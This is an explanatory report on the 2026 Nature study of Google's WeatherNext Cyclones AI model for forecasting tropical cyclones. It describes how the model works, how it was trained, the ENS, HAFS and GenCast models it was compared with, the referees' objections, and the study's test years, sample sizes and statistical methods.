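# How much more accurate WeatherNext is than physics-based models at forecasting tropical cyclones: the 2026 Nature study

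## Tropical cyclone forecasts and the models compared

WeatherNext Cyclones (WN-C) is Google's artificial-intelligence model for forecasting tropical cyclones, the rotating storms called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Alet, Andersson and colleagues report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (*Nature*, 6 August 2026) that WN-C forecasts a storm's path, strength and size about a day further ahead than the leading physics-based models. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's statement on the paper, WN-C's three-day forecasts are on average about as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

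The paper has 32 authors, most of whom did the work at Google DeepMind or Google Research. Nine are from outside Google, at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), and the UK Met Office. Some of the people who would use the model therefore helped to test it. They know how forecasters judge a model, but their involvement means the paper is not an outside evaluation. Nature's *熱帯低気圧をAIで予報する* ("Forecasting tropical cyclones with AI") lists the study as the cover story of the 17 September 2026 issue, where it begins on page 680. The journal also published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as the *Peer Review File* (2026). WN-C was called CycloneCast in the first draft.

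### What a cyclone forecast contains

A forecast of a tropical cyclone has three main parts. The track is the path of the storm's centre, given as a series of latitudes and longitudes. The intensity is the storm's maximum sustained wind speed, which US agencies average over one minute and give in knots (kt; one knot is 1.85 km/h). The wind radii describe the storm's size by how far from the centre winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 kt reach. Because storms are lopsided, forecasters give each distance separately for the north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west quadrants, which makes twelve numbers for each moment of the forecast. The 34 kt threshold marks a tropical storm and the 64 kt threshold a hurricane. Two hurricanes with the same peak wind can have very different radii, and the larger one will bring damaging wind to a much longer stretch of coast.

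Alet and colleagues illustrate their model with Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024. Their example forecast starts from the state of the atmosphere at 00:00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) on 7 October and predicts landfall about 66 hours later. Those 66 hours are the lead time, which is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. The same forecast also gives Milton's position at other lead times, such as 24 and 48 hours, up to 15 days. Errors generally grow with lead time because small mistakes in the starting state get larger as the forecast proceeds, so an accuracy figure means little without its lead time.

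Forecasts are uncertain because nobody knows the exact starting state of the atmosphere and no model is perfect. Forecasting centres therefore make a set of forecasts for the same period, called an ensemble, and use the differences between the forecasts, called members, to express the uncertainty. If 40 of 50 members had shown Hurricane Milton coming ashore on one stretch of the Florida coast and the other ten had shown it going further south, a forecaster could have put the chance of landfall on the first stretch at about 80%, provided that the ensemble's past probabilities had proved reliable.

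Forecasters who want a single best forecast usually use the ensemble mean, the average of the members. For position, Alet and colleagues take the centre point of the storm's positions in the members where it still exists, and only while at least 30% of the members (15 of 50) still have it. Averaging tends to reduce error, because one member's error to the left partly cancels another's to the right. But the mean may not match any plausible storm. If a hurricane turns north in half the members and keeps moving west in the other half, the mean runs between the two groups, where no member has the storm.

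The study uses two kinds of record of what the atmosphere did. The first, an analysis, is the best estimate of the whole global atmosphere at one moment. A weather centre makes it by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model, a procedure called data assimilation. For Milton, the analysis for midnight on 7 October gives wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at points all over the globe. Forecasts start from an analysis, and WN-C starts from the one made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). WN-C therefore replaces the forecasting step of a conventional system but still relies on data assimilation for its starting state.

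A best track is the agencies' reviewed record of one storm's position, strength and size at six-hour intervals. The study treats it as the truth when scoring cyclone forecasts. The track error, for example, is the great-circle distance between the forecast centre and the best-track centre. An analysis would be a poor standard for intensity, because its grid is too coarse to represent a cyclone's peak wind. The best tracks come from IBTrACS, an international archive that gathers the records of many agencies. Some agencies average the wind over ten minutes, which smooths out short peaks and gives a lower figure for the same storm than a one-minute average. Alet and colleagues therefore use, for every ocean, the entries from the NHC and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center, which both report one-minute winds.

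### Why track and intensity have needed different models

A physics-based model, also called a numerical weather prediction model, divides the atmosphere into boxes. Starting from an analysis, a supercomputer uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how the wind, temperature, moisture and pressure in each box will change over a short time step. It repeats the calculation from each new result until it reaches the end of the forecast. The equations can't capture processes smaller than a box, so the model represents them with approximate formulas. For tropical cyclones, the most important of these processes is convection, the rising of warm, moist air in thunderstorms.

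A cyclone's path depends mostly on weather patterns much larger than a model's grid box. The broad winds around the storm, called the steering flow, carry it along, and high- and low-pressure systems thousands of kilometres away can bend that flow within a few days. A good track forecast therefore needs a good forecast of the surrounding weather, which at long lead times means the whole globe's, but it doesn't need much detail in the eye of the storm.

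A hurricane draws its energy from warm water, and its strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye. Changes in its intensity depend on heat, moisture and air motion within this small core. A whole eye can fit inside one box of a 28 km grid. A model with boxes that large spreads the peak wind over too wide an area and so underestimates the storm's intensity. A physics-based model needs a grid of about 2 km or finer to compute the eyewall directly.

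A 2 km grid over the whole globe would be the obvious remedy, but it would take too much computation. Halving the grid spacing gives four times as many boxes in each layer of the atmosphere. The time step also has to shrink by roughly half to keep the calculation stable, so the run takes about eight times as much computation. Going from 9 km to 2 km over the same area would therefore take about 90 times as much, and an ensemble of 50 would multiply that by 50 again. Alet and colleagues wrote in reply to a referee that fine resolution "trades off against domain and ensemble size". A centre can run fine boxes over a small area, or coarser boxes over the globe with many members.

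Forecasters have used both global models and regional hurricane models. In his slide presentation *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, John Cangialosi, an NHC forecaster and one of the paper's authors, rates global models as good for track but unsuited to intensity, and regional hurricane models as good for intensity but less good for track.

Regional hurricane models forecast tracks less accurately, even though they cover a wide area around the storm as well as its core. One of the referees asked why, and the authors gave three reasons in the *Peer Review File*, drawing on discussions with NHC forecasters. First, a regional model computes on nested grids of different sizes, and the exchange between them can lose some of the global pattern that drives the steering flow. Second, its developers have tuned some of its approximate formulas mainly for intensity. Third, it makes a single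 forecast, so its errors don't cancel as they do in an ensemble mean. Running an ensemble with such fine grid boxes would take too much computing.

### The comparison models

Alet and colleagues mainly compared WN-C with the global physics-based model ENS, the regional physics-based model HAFS and the AI model GenCast. They chose these three to represent the best performance on track, intensity and wind radii in 2023 and 2024, the years of the main test. Choosing models that performed well in the test years makes the comparison harder for WN-C. The supplementary comparisons include five more models. The table gives technical details of all eight, taken from the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* as of 1 June 2026. Where a model has several grids, the finest one follows the storm.

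| Model | Developer | Area | Grid spacing (km) | Forecasts per run | Longest forecast (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | ECMWF | Global | 9 | 50 | 360 |
| HRES | ECMWF | Global | 9 | 1 | 240 |
| GEFS | US weather service | Global | 25 | 31 | 384 |
| HAFS-A | US weather service and partners | Regional | 5.4 and 1.8 | 1 | 126 |
| HAFS-B | US weather service and partners | Regional | 6 and 2 | 1 | 126 |
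| HWRF | US weather service and partners | Regional | 13.5, 4.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 126 |
| HMON | US weather service and partners | Regional | 18, 6 and 2 | 1 | 126 |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Global | 28 | 50 | 168 (as the NHC receives it) |

The study's main comparison for track forecasts is ENS, the ECMWF's global ensemble. Its members differ because the centre slightly varies the starting state and adds random changes to the formulas for small-scale processes. On 27 June 2023, during the test period, the ECMWF refined the ensemble's grid from 0.2° to 0.1°, its present spacing of about 9 km. About three quarters of the cyclones in the global test, and almost all of those in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, came after the change.

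HRES is the ECMWF's single forecast. It once had a much finer grid than the ensemble, but since the upgrade the two have had about the same spacing, so they now differ mainly in the number of runs. In the study, WN-C starts from the operational analysis, which is the first step of each HRES forecast, before the model has moved forward in time. GEFS, the Global Ensemble Forecast System, is the American counterpart of ENS. It has fewer members and a coarser grid, and it runs four times a day.

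For intensity, the main comparison is with HAFS, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency. HAFS entered service on 27 June 2023 after about five years of development, according to NOAA's *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program*. It has an outer grid over the region and, inside it, a finer grid called the moving nest, which travels with the storm. On the outer grid, HAFS uses approximate formulas for convection, as global models do. It uses none in the nest, where the grid boxes are small enough for the equations to simulate thunderstorms directly. The model also exchanges heat and motion with an ocean model. In a NOAA presentation on HAFS, Zhang and Liu list as another advantage its use of detailed measurements from reconnaissance flights to describe the storm's inner core at the start of the forecast.

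HAFS comes in two versions, A and B, and the study uses version A. The study gives its resolution as 6 km for the outer grid and 2 km for the nest, but the National Hurricane Center (NHC) now lists 5.4 and 1.8 km for version A, and 6 and 2 km for version B. The NHC's list dates from 2026 and the main test covers 2023 and 2024, so a later upgrade may explain the difference, which is too small to affect the reasoning about resolution. More importantly, the NHC files that supplied the HAFS forecasts cover only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, so the study has no comparison with HAFS for western Pacific typhoons or Indian Ocean cyclones.

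HWRF, the Hurricane Weather Research and Forecasting system, is the older US regional model, and HAFS inherited its moving nest from it. NOAA invested heavily in HWRF from about 2010. Its innermost grid, at 1.5 km, is finer than HAFS's, but its outermost grid is more than twice as coarse. HWRF has run continuously for longer than any other regional hurricane model, and Alet and colleagues use its record to measure how fast intensity forecasts improved in the past. HMON, the Hurricane Multi-scale Ocean-coupled Non-hydrostatic model, came after HWRF and before HAFS. "Non-hydrostatic" means the model computes the vertical acceleration of air directly instead of assuming that pressure always balances the air's weight, an assumption that fails inside strong thunderstorms.

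GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier ensemble model, is a neural network that contains no equations of motion. It learned how the global atmosphere changes from one state to the next by training on ERA5, the ECMWF's archive of past weather. GenCast is a diffusion model, so it starts each forecast step with random noise and turns the noise into a weather map over about 40 passes through the network. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. Google later trained GenCast further on the ECMWF's operational analyses and runs that version as WeatherNext Gen.

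GenCast was trained on coarse-grid maps that make cyclones look weaker than they are, so its forecasts make them too weak as well. In the ECMWF article *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe remarkable progress by AI weather models on tracks but a persistent tendency to underestimate strength. Alet and colleagues judged that comparing WN-C with GenCast's raw wind speeds would be too easy a test. They instead estimated GenCast's maximum wind from its forecast of the storm's central pressure, using a formula that Atkinson and Holliday published in 1977 and adjusting its parameters to fit. One referee doubted that they should alter a rival model at all, and they responded by adding the uncorrected results to the supplement. The correction makes the intensity comparison fairer to GenCast, but it cannot supply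 wind radii, which GenCast does not forecast, so on storm size the study compares WN-C only with physics-based models.

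## How WeatherNext Cyclones makes a forecast

WN-C forecasts a storm's track, intensity and wind radii without solving equations of motion. A neural network predicts global weather in six-hour steps. At each step, it also maps where tropical cyclones are likely to be and how strong and large a storm at each location would be. A small separate program, the tracker, turns these maps into the positions, wind speeds and radii that forecasters use.

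*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind WN-C, the functional generative network (FGN), as a general weather model. WN-C has almost the same network but also learns from storm records. One referee complained in both rounds of review that the Nature manuscript presented FGN as new. The authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that the Nature paper incorporates the 2025 preprint, which they had not submitted to any other journal.

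### One six-hour step

For the Milton forecast, the network receives two ECMWF analyses, one for the forecast's start at 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2024 and one for six hours earlier. Together they show the weather's current state and how it is changing.

Each analysis is a set of maps on a 0.25° grid, with points about 28 km apart at the equator and just over a million points in total. The maps give temperature, humidity, three components of wind and the height of the pressure surface at each of 13 atmospheric levels. Five more maps give surface air temperature, two components of surface wind, sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature. The network also receives the terrain, coastlines, latitude and longitude of each point, time of day and time of year.

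It uses all this to predict the same weather maps for 06:00, plus the rainfall over the six hours. The output is 84 maps containing about 87 million numbers.

Most of the calculation takes place on a different set of points. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page that documents an independent conversion of the released model, describes a mesh of 40,962 points spread almost evenly over the globe. Neighbouring points are roughly 120 km apart. One part of the network transfers the weather data from the grid to this mesh. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then passes information between mesh points through 24 layers, and a last part transfers the result back to the grid. Each layer connects a point to others up to 32 mesh steps away, or nearly 4,000 km, so distant pressure systems can influence the forecast for Milton's surroundings within a single forecast step.

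For the next step, the network uses the midnight analysis and its own prediction for 06:00 to predict the weather at 12:00. From the third step onwards, both inputs are its own predictions. The forecast reaches Milton's predicted landfall, at 66 hours, after eleven steps, and day 15 after sixty.

WN-C runs its network once per step, whereas GenCast runs its network about 40 times. In the preprint, Alet and colleagues found that FGN produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, even though FGN has about three times as many adjustable parameters (180 million in each trained copy) and takes twice as many steps.

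### Turning storm records into maps

The best tracks in IBTrACS are stored as tables, but the network works with maps, so Alet and colleagues had to convert the tables into maps that it could learn to predict.

One map shows where storms exist. It has a Gaussian kernel around each recorded centre, a smooth hump that has the value 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. A length of 120 km sets its width. Because the hump is broad, a near miss still overlaps the target, and the error grows with the distance between the predicted and recorded centres. If the map marked only the grid point nearest the centre, a prediction one point away would score as badly as one on the other side of the ocean.

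The other storm maps hold the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure, the radius at which its strongest winds blow, and the twelve wind radii. These maps have values only near a recorded centre, and the blank points elsewhere don't count in training. The network therefore learns to predict how strong a storm would be if its centre were at a given point, which separates the storm's strength from its position. In a forecast for Milton, the network could give a low probability that the centre lies at a certain point and still predict a 130 kt wind for a storm centred there.

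The authors told a referee that blank maps would be hard to use in a diffusion model such as GenCast. During training, a diffusion model's input includes a noisy version of the correct answer. The developers would have to fill the blanks with a placeholder value, and the pattern of placeholders would reveal where the storm was.

Another referee asked them to test other values for the 120 km length, since so much depends on it. They declined because each test would require retraining the model, which takes a lot of computation. They said they chose 120 km because it makes the hump wide enough to cover several grid points but narrow enough to keep simultaneous storms apart, and because the ECMWF and the NHC use discs of similar size to check wind probabilities. Nobody has shown that 120 km is the best value.

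The storm records are also missing many wind radii. Where a storm's maximum wind was below the threshold for a given radius, the researchers entered zero, because a storm that peaks at 45 kt has no 50 kt winds. They also used wind speeds from agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia. For each agency, they fitted a linear formula to convert its figures to the American ones, and they trained the network to predict the average of the converted values as an additional map. They did not use this map in scoring.

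### How the tracker reads a storm

For a storm that already exists, the tracker starts at the observed position. In the tests on past seasons, that position came from the best track. In live use, it comes from agencies' real-time storm reports. At each six-hour step, the tracker searches near the previous position for the corresponding hump in the existence map and places the storm's centre there. It ignores candidates with a value below 0.3, a threshold the researchers chose by judgement. It can also start a new track where a hump appears without an existing storm, so WN-C can forecast storms that have not formed yet.

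The centre usually falls between grid points. To find the maximum wind, the tracker takes a weighted average of the values at the four surrounding points on the wind map, giving the nearest point the most weight. It reads the pressure and the radii in the same way. (An earlier version, which ran live until September 2025, averaged more broadly and blurred the radii.)

Most AI weather models have no storm maps, so their users apply a conventional tracker such as TempestExtremes to the weather maps. TempestExtremes finds a centre of low pressure with warm air above it and takes the strongest surface wind nearby as the storm's intensity. That wind is too weak on a 28 km grid. WN-C instead predicts the maximum wind separately, and its prediction can be much higher than any value on its surface wind maps.

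### How ensemble members differ

A neural network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, so WN-C uses two sources of variation to produce an ensemble of forecasts.

One is random noise, which each member draws at every step as 32 numbers from a normal distribution. Many layers of the network rescale the values that pass through them, using a multiplier and an offset. In an ordinary network these are fixed after training, but in WN-C they depend on the 32 numbers, so each draw makes the network behave slightly differently. The preprint's formula for this is θ = θ* + Δε, where θ* is the network's average set of parameters, ε is the list of random numbers, and Δ is a learned matrix that converts them into changes to the parameters. Alet and colleagues compare the method with the random changes that physics-based ensembles make to their formulas for small-scale processes.

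The other source of variation is the network itself, because WN-C consists of four copies, each trained separately from a different random start. The copies learn slightly different rules from the same history, and the differences between their forecasts reflect uncertainty about the model. Each ensemble member uses one copy for all 60 steps. In the standard ensemble of 50, two copies produce 13 members each and the other two produce 12 each. The authors told a referee that they had informally tried more than four copies and seen no significant gain.

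WN-C starts every ensemble member from the same conditions, whereas ENS varies them between members. All 50 members for Milton, for example, begin from the same two analyses. The authors suggested in their first draft that the method also represented uncertainty about the starting state, but corrected this when a referee questioned it. The ensemble's spread can still reflect errors in the analyses indirectly, because training favours a spread that matches the forecast's actual errors, whatever caused them.

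### What training rewards

During training, the network makes two predictions from the same input with different random numbers. Alet and colleagues score the pair with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards an ensemble for being close to the truth and honest about its uncertainty. If the two predictions of some quantity are x₁ and x₂ and the true value is y, the score is

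½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

and lower is better. When the truth lies between the two predictions, the score is zero. When both fall on the same side, the score equals the distance from the truth to the nearer one. Suppose a storm's wind is really 120 kt. Predictions of 110 and 125 kt score 0, and predictions of 100 and 110 kt score 10.

Over many cases, the network's average score is best when the spread of its predictions matches the real uncertainty. The two predictions are drawn independently, so the network can't ensure that they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the spread is too wide, both will often land far away on the same side, and if it is too narrow, they will nearly always miss on the same side.

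The training score is a weighted average over all the maps and points. The maps of storm existence, wind speed and pressure get extra weight because storms cover very little of the globe.

Referee 1 was concerned that a model could score well at every point and still produce physically inconsistent weather, because each quantity is scored separately at each point. For example, an ensemble member might place Milton's lowest pressure away from the centre of its winds.

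In the preprint, Alet and colleagues speculate about why this mostly doesn't happen. All the variation among the 87 million output numbers of one network comes from 32 random numbers, which act in the same way across the whole globe. The network can't adjust each point independently, so the easiest way to score well everywhere may be to learn how conditions at different points vary together.

The test results are better established. The response to the referee compares WN-C with GenCast on averages and maximum values over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. A model can predict these well only if neighbouring points vary together realistically. WN-C had the better CRPS for every average and for 99% of the maximum values. The preprint still shows faint honeycomb patterns, which follow the shape of the mesh, in forecasts of humidity at high altitude, and it suggests that 32 random numbers may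 be slightly too few.

### Training data and costs

Google DeepMind says it trained the network on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The atmospheric data come from ERA5 for 1979 to early 2018 and from the ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 onwards. The network trains on the operational analyses last because its live forecasts have to start from them.

Training begins on a coarse 1° grid with 12-hour steps and later moves to a 0.25° grid with six-hour steps. One short stage trains only the part of the network that produces the storm maps, and then the whole network trains on weather and storms together. In the final stage, the network predicts up to eight steps in a row, with each prediction fed back in, and the score is averaged over all of them. This trains it to work from its own imperfect output. Eight steps cover only two days, so the other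 13 days of a forecast depend on what WN-C learned over shorter periods.

Training one copy took about four days and 560 TPU-days of computing, according to the *Peer Review File*. A TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is Google's specialised chip for neural networks. The four copies therefore took about 2,240 TPU-days in total.

Running the model takes much less computation. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one TPU, and the forecasts in an ensemble can run at the same time on different TPUs. For the standard ensemble, Google runs 64 forecasts on 64 TPUs and keeps 50. An ensemble of 1,000 forecasts takes about 20 minutes on 256 TPUs, including the time to save the results.

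*Ask a Scientist*, a Google interview with Ferran Alet (Hunt, 2026), contrasts physics-based models that need building-sized supercomputers with AI models that can run on a single TPU. The comparison is fair only for the forecasting step, because the ECMWF still needs a supercomputer to produce the analysis WN-C starts from, and physics-based models helped produce the archives it was trained on.

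### What the storm records contribute

Unlike the weather-only FGN, WN-C is trained on storm records and takes its storm forecasts from its own storm maps instead of a conventional tracker. Alet and colleagues tested these two changes separately on forecasts for 2023, using ablations, which remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes.

To isolate the effect of training on storm records, the researchers applied TempestExtremes to the weather maps of both the weather-only model and WN-C. Any difference had to come from what the network had learned about the weather in general from those records. The training reduced track errors by a marginal but statistically significant amount at lead times from 5.25 to 7 days, and the change in intensity error was negligible.

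To isolate the effect of the storm maps, the researchers kept WN-C's network the same and changed only the tracker. Reading the storm from the learned maps consistently reduced intensity errors and slightly improved the track at short lead times. The learned tracker can place the storm's centre between grid points, while TempestExtremes rounds it to a point on a 28 km grid, and this rounding accounts for a noticeable part of the error when the total error is small.

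Most of WN-C's skill at forecasting tracks must therefore come from its forecast of the global weather. This is supported by results in the preprint for storms from 2023. The weather-only FGN's average track was about as accurate at three days as GenCast's was at two, and this advantage of roughly 24 hours lasted to 5.5 days. Part of the advantage arose because TempestExtremes works better with FGN's six-hour steps than with GenCast's 12-hour steps, but a 12-hour version of FGN was still more accurate than GenCast at lead times beyond two days.

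In their first reply to the referees, the authors describe the effect of joint training more strongly. They call it "critical" and write that it "significantly reduces position error" even with a conventional tracker. The reduction was statistically significant, but it was marginal and appeared only at long lead times. They also credit joint training with a substantial reduction in intensity error, but that comparison changed the tracker as well as the training, and the separate tests show that the gain came with the learned maps. Later in the same reply, they write that joint training "slightly improves" tracks, which fits the published results better.

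### Inferring a storm's core without simulating it

The network uses the weather maps to predict the storm maps, but it doesn't use the storm maps to predict the next weather. This was Referee 1's main objection. In the version that Hugging Face documents, the program discards the storm maps after each step and passes on only the weather.

Suppose WN-C predicts that Milton will have winds of 150 kt in 24 hours. Its weather maps for that time show a much weaker vortex, because their grid is too coarse to capture the peak winds. WN-C computes the next step from that weaker vortex, without using the 150 kt figure. In HAFS, by contrast, the simulated eyewall and the air around it influence each other throughout the forecast.

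The referee concluded that WN-C is "a global field forecasting system augmented by a cyclone-aware diagnostic/downscaling module". Downscaling means estimating fine detail from coarse data. On this view, the paper exaggerated by using the phrase "paradigm shift" and should not describe the model as resolving or simulating a storm's core.

The authors accepted that the storm maps have no influence on later weather, and changed their wording to say that the model "infers" a storm's properties. They still defended joint training. They argued that a separate network that estimated storms from weather maps would have fewer than 5,000 storms to learn from, whereas a joint network can first learn how the atmosphere behaves from terabytes of weather data and then apply that knowledge to storms. They added that one model is simpler to maintain than two.

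Their argument is plausible, but the ablations don't test it. The ablations compare WN-C's learned maps with a conventional tracker, which isn't trained on storm records. A direct test would be to train a second network to estimate storm intensity from the weather-only FGN's maps, then compare its estimates with WN-C's. Without that experiment, the evidence shows that learning intensity from storm records works much better than reading it off the wind maps, but not that the learning has to happen inside the weather model.

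The referee was also concerned that the forecast wind speed might jump up and down, because WN-C estimates it at each step without using its own previous estimate. The authors replied that they had left the previous estimate out deliberately, because in live use the first one would come from real-time storm reports, whose errors differ from those of the reviewed best tracks used in training. They added that false jumps would produce many false alarms of rapid intensification, which they had not seen. They could not rule out minor inconsistencies, but forecasters had not reported any sudden jumps.

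WN-C's measured accuracy is still valid even though it infers a storm's winds instead of simulating them, but this approach limits what forecasters can learn from the model. HAFS simulates the winds, rain and temperature inside the storm in detail, so a meteorologist can examine them to see why the storm is strengthening. WN-C describes the core with only a few numbers, without an explanation of how it arrived at them.

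### How coarse the data are

Google DeepMind states that WN-C needs only data with a resolution of 28 by 28 km, "100x coarser than traditional models". Whether that is right depends on which traditional model is used for comparison and on whether grid boxes are compared by side length or by area. The table shows the grid spacings of WN-C and a smaller version, WN-C Mini, divided by the spacings that the study gives for ENS and HAFS.

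| Compared with | WN-C (28 km), by length | WN-C, by area | Mini (111 km), by length | Mini, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS (9 km) | 3 times | 10 times | 12 times | 150 times |
| HAFS, outer grid (6 km) | 5 times | 22 times | 19 times | 340 times |
| HAFS, moving nest (2 km) | 14 times | 196 times | 56 times | 3,100 times |

WN-C's grid is on the order of 100 times coarser only when compared by area with the fine nest of a regional hurricane model. It is about ten times coarser by area, and three times by length, than the grid of ENS, its main rival at forecasting cyclone tracks. WN-C's data also come partly from a finer model, because the ECMWF produces its analysis with a model on a 9 km grid and WN-C receives a coarser version of that analysis.

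Even so, the resolution is surprisingly low for intensity forecasts. Mini's grid is even coarser, at 1°, with boxes about 111 km wide, so the eye and eyewall of many hurricanes would fit inside one box. Mini also has fewer layers than WN-C and one trained copy instead of four. Alet and colleagues found it less accurate than WN-C but mostly better than the earlier models on track, intensity and storm size. Its ensemble spread is too wide at short lead times, which makes its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable.

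Mini is a light demonstration model for people with little computing power. It completes a 15-day forecast in 20 to 25 seconds on an older TPU. According to Hugging Face, the full model needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for one ensemble member, and a single six-hour step took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a 15-day forecast would take just over an hour and a half. Google has released the code and trained parameters of both models for anyone to use.

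It is still unclear why such coarse data are enough. The authors give part of an answer in their reply to Referee 1. A coarse map can't show a hurricane's peak wind, but it contains other signs of the storm's strength, including its pressure, temperature and humidity, and the network can learn how these relate to the wind speeds in the best tracks. That helps to explain how WN-C can estimate a storm's intensity at a given moment. It is harder to explain how the model predicts intensity several days ahead, because the changes depend partly on thunderstorms in the eyewall that its maps don't show. Google DeepMind calls this an open research question and has invited other scientists to investigate it.

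## Which storms, basins and lead times were scored, and by what rules

Alet and colleagues tested WN-C mainly on the tropical cyclones of 2023 and 2024, in every ocean where they form, and added a narrower test on 2025. Most of the scoring rules come from the NHC, which grades its own forecasts after each season. They follow the procedure in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* by Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), two forecasters who also co-wrote the WN-C paper.

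### Years and basins

Meteorologists divide the tropical oceans into basins, such as the North Atlantic, the East Pacific and the North Indian Ocean. The 2023–2024 test covers the global models in every basin, but HAFS only in the North Atlantic and East Pacific.

The authors trained WN-C separately for each test year so that it wasn't tested on storms it had already learned from. For the 2023 storms, they used training data up to the end of 2022. For the 2024 storms, they added data from 2023 and repeated the same procedure. A weather centre would also have only past years' data to train on at the start of a season.

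This keeps the outcomes of the 2023 and 2024 storms out of the training data, but the authors already knew those outcomes when they settled parts of the design. For example, the tracker in the published version dates from September 2025. The 2025 season is a stricter check in this respect because WN-C issued live forecasts from June.

The authors added the 2025 test during the review because the editor had stressed the model's practical use; no referee had asked for it. The IBTrACS records for 2025 were still provisional. Outside the NHC's two basins, agencies had not finished classifying each storm's stage of development, which the scoring rules require, and the US wind values were less reliable. The authors therefore tested only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, and only single-value forecasts such as the ensemble mean, not probabilities.

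Scoring against best tracks may have been more careful than necessary for storm positions alone. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* scores tracks against the positions that agencies report in real time, and notes that switching to best tracks later usually makes only minor differences to a season's error statistics. That finding doesn't cover wind speeds, wind radii or storm classification.

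The 2025 Atlantic season was also unusual. According to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the season had 13 tropical storms and five hurricanes, and the NHC issued fewer forecasts than average. Three of the hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, a number only 2005 has exceeded. A few extreme storms therefore make up much of that year's Atlantic sample.

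The late addition explains why accounts of the study give different years. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors let the editor decide whether the abstract and introduction should say 2023–2024 or 2023–2025. Google DeepMind's statement gives the test period as 2023 to 2024, although one of its charts shows yearly errors up to 2025. The cover summary in Nature gives 2023–2025. Neither range is wrong, but only the single-value results for the North Atlantic and East Pacific rest on three seasons, while claims about all basins, or about probabilities, rest on two.

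### Lead times and sample sizes

WN-C forecasts run to 15 days, but none of the storm tests goes that far. One referee noted that the abstract mentioned 15 days while the text had little evidence beyond five days. The authors replied that they had extended each test as far as the data would support.

| Test | Years | Area | Longest lead time | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, with HAFS | 2023–2024 | North Atlantic and East Pacific | About 5 days | HAFS runs for only 126 hours |
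| Paired, without HAFS | 2023–2024 | All basins | 7 days | Few cyclones last longer |
| Unpaired | 2023–2024 | All basins | 10 days | The storm tracks from ENS end there |
| General weather | 2023 | Whole globe | 15 days | ENS and WN-C forecasts end there |

The 15 days in the abstract is therefore the length of the forecasts, and WN-C's forecasts of individual cyclones are untested for the last five of those days. The unpaired results for days 7 and 10 also use only the forecasts that start at midnight and noon UTC, because the other two daily runs of ENS stop at 6.25 days.

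The general weather test compares forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity with the ECMWF's analyses and does not score cyclones separately. One year is enough because there is weather to score everywhere every day. The comparison with ENS uses two runs a day and eight of the 13 atmospheric levels, which is what the public archive of ENS forecasts contains.

The cyclone samples are much smaller. The table gives the number of cases in four of the paired comparisons, where a case is one forecast of one storm at one lead time.

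| Models compared with WN-C | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAFS-A, HAFS-B, HWRF and HMON | 718 | 530 | 390 | 292 | 216 | – | – |
| ENS, GEFS and HRES | 720 | 534 | 390 | 148 | 103 | – | – |
| GenCast, with and without its wind correction | 1,157 | 915 | 714 | 548 | 407 | 300 | 211 |
| WN-C Mini, GenCast, ENS and HAFS (track) | 654 | 491 | 362 | 264 | 188 | 291 | 198 |

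The first two rows cover the North Atlantic and East Pacific in 2023 and 2024. The NHC issued 347 official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2024, a number Cangialosi and Martinez describe as slightly above the long-term average.

Sample sizes fall with lead time because a forecast counts only if the storm still exists at the time being forecast. In the comparison with the regional models, the day-5 sample is less than a third the size of the day-1 sample and contains only storms that lasted at least five days. The average errors at day 1 and day 5 therefore come from different mixes of storms.

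The number of cases changes abruptly in two rows because of the models' schedules. In the comparison with the other global models, it falls from 390 at day 3 to 148 at day 4, probably because two of the four daily HRES runs ended before day 4 at the time. In the last row, it rises from 188 at day 5 to 291 at day 6 because HAFS, which covers only two basins, drops out and storms from other oceans can be included. The errors at days 5 and 6 therefore come from different sets of storms.

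### Statistical significance

The 718 cases at day 1 are not independent. A ten-day storm, with a new forecast every six hours, can supply about 36 of them, and forecasts made six hours apart tend to have similar errors. If one model gets the steering flow around a hurricane wrong, it may do worse than the other in a dozen cases for that one reason.

Alet and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap over storms. They draw storms at random from the sample, with repeats, until they have as many as they started with. Each time they draw a storm, they include all its forecasts. They then recalculate the difference between the two models' average errors, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. If the advantage depends on a few storms, it will shrink or change sign in many of the samples, because those storms will often be missing. Alet and colleagues test for significance at the usual 5%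 level (p < 0.05).

The unpaired scores come from maps that each cover many storms, so they can't be resampled storm by storm. The study instead treats them as a time series and uses a method that accounts for correlation between errors at neighbouring times.

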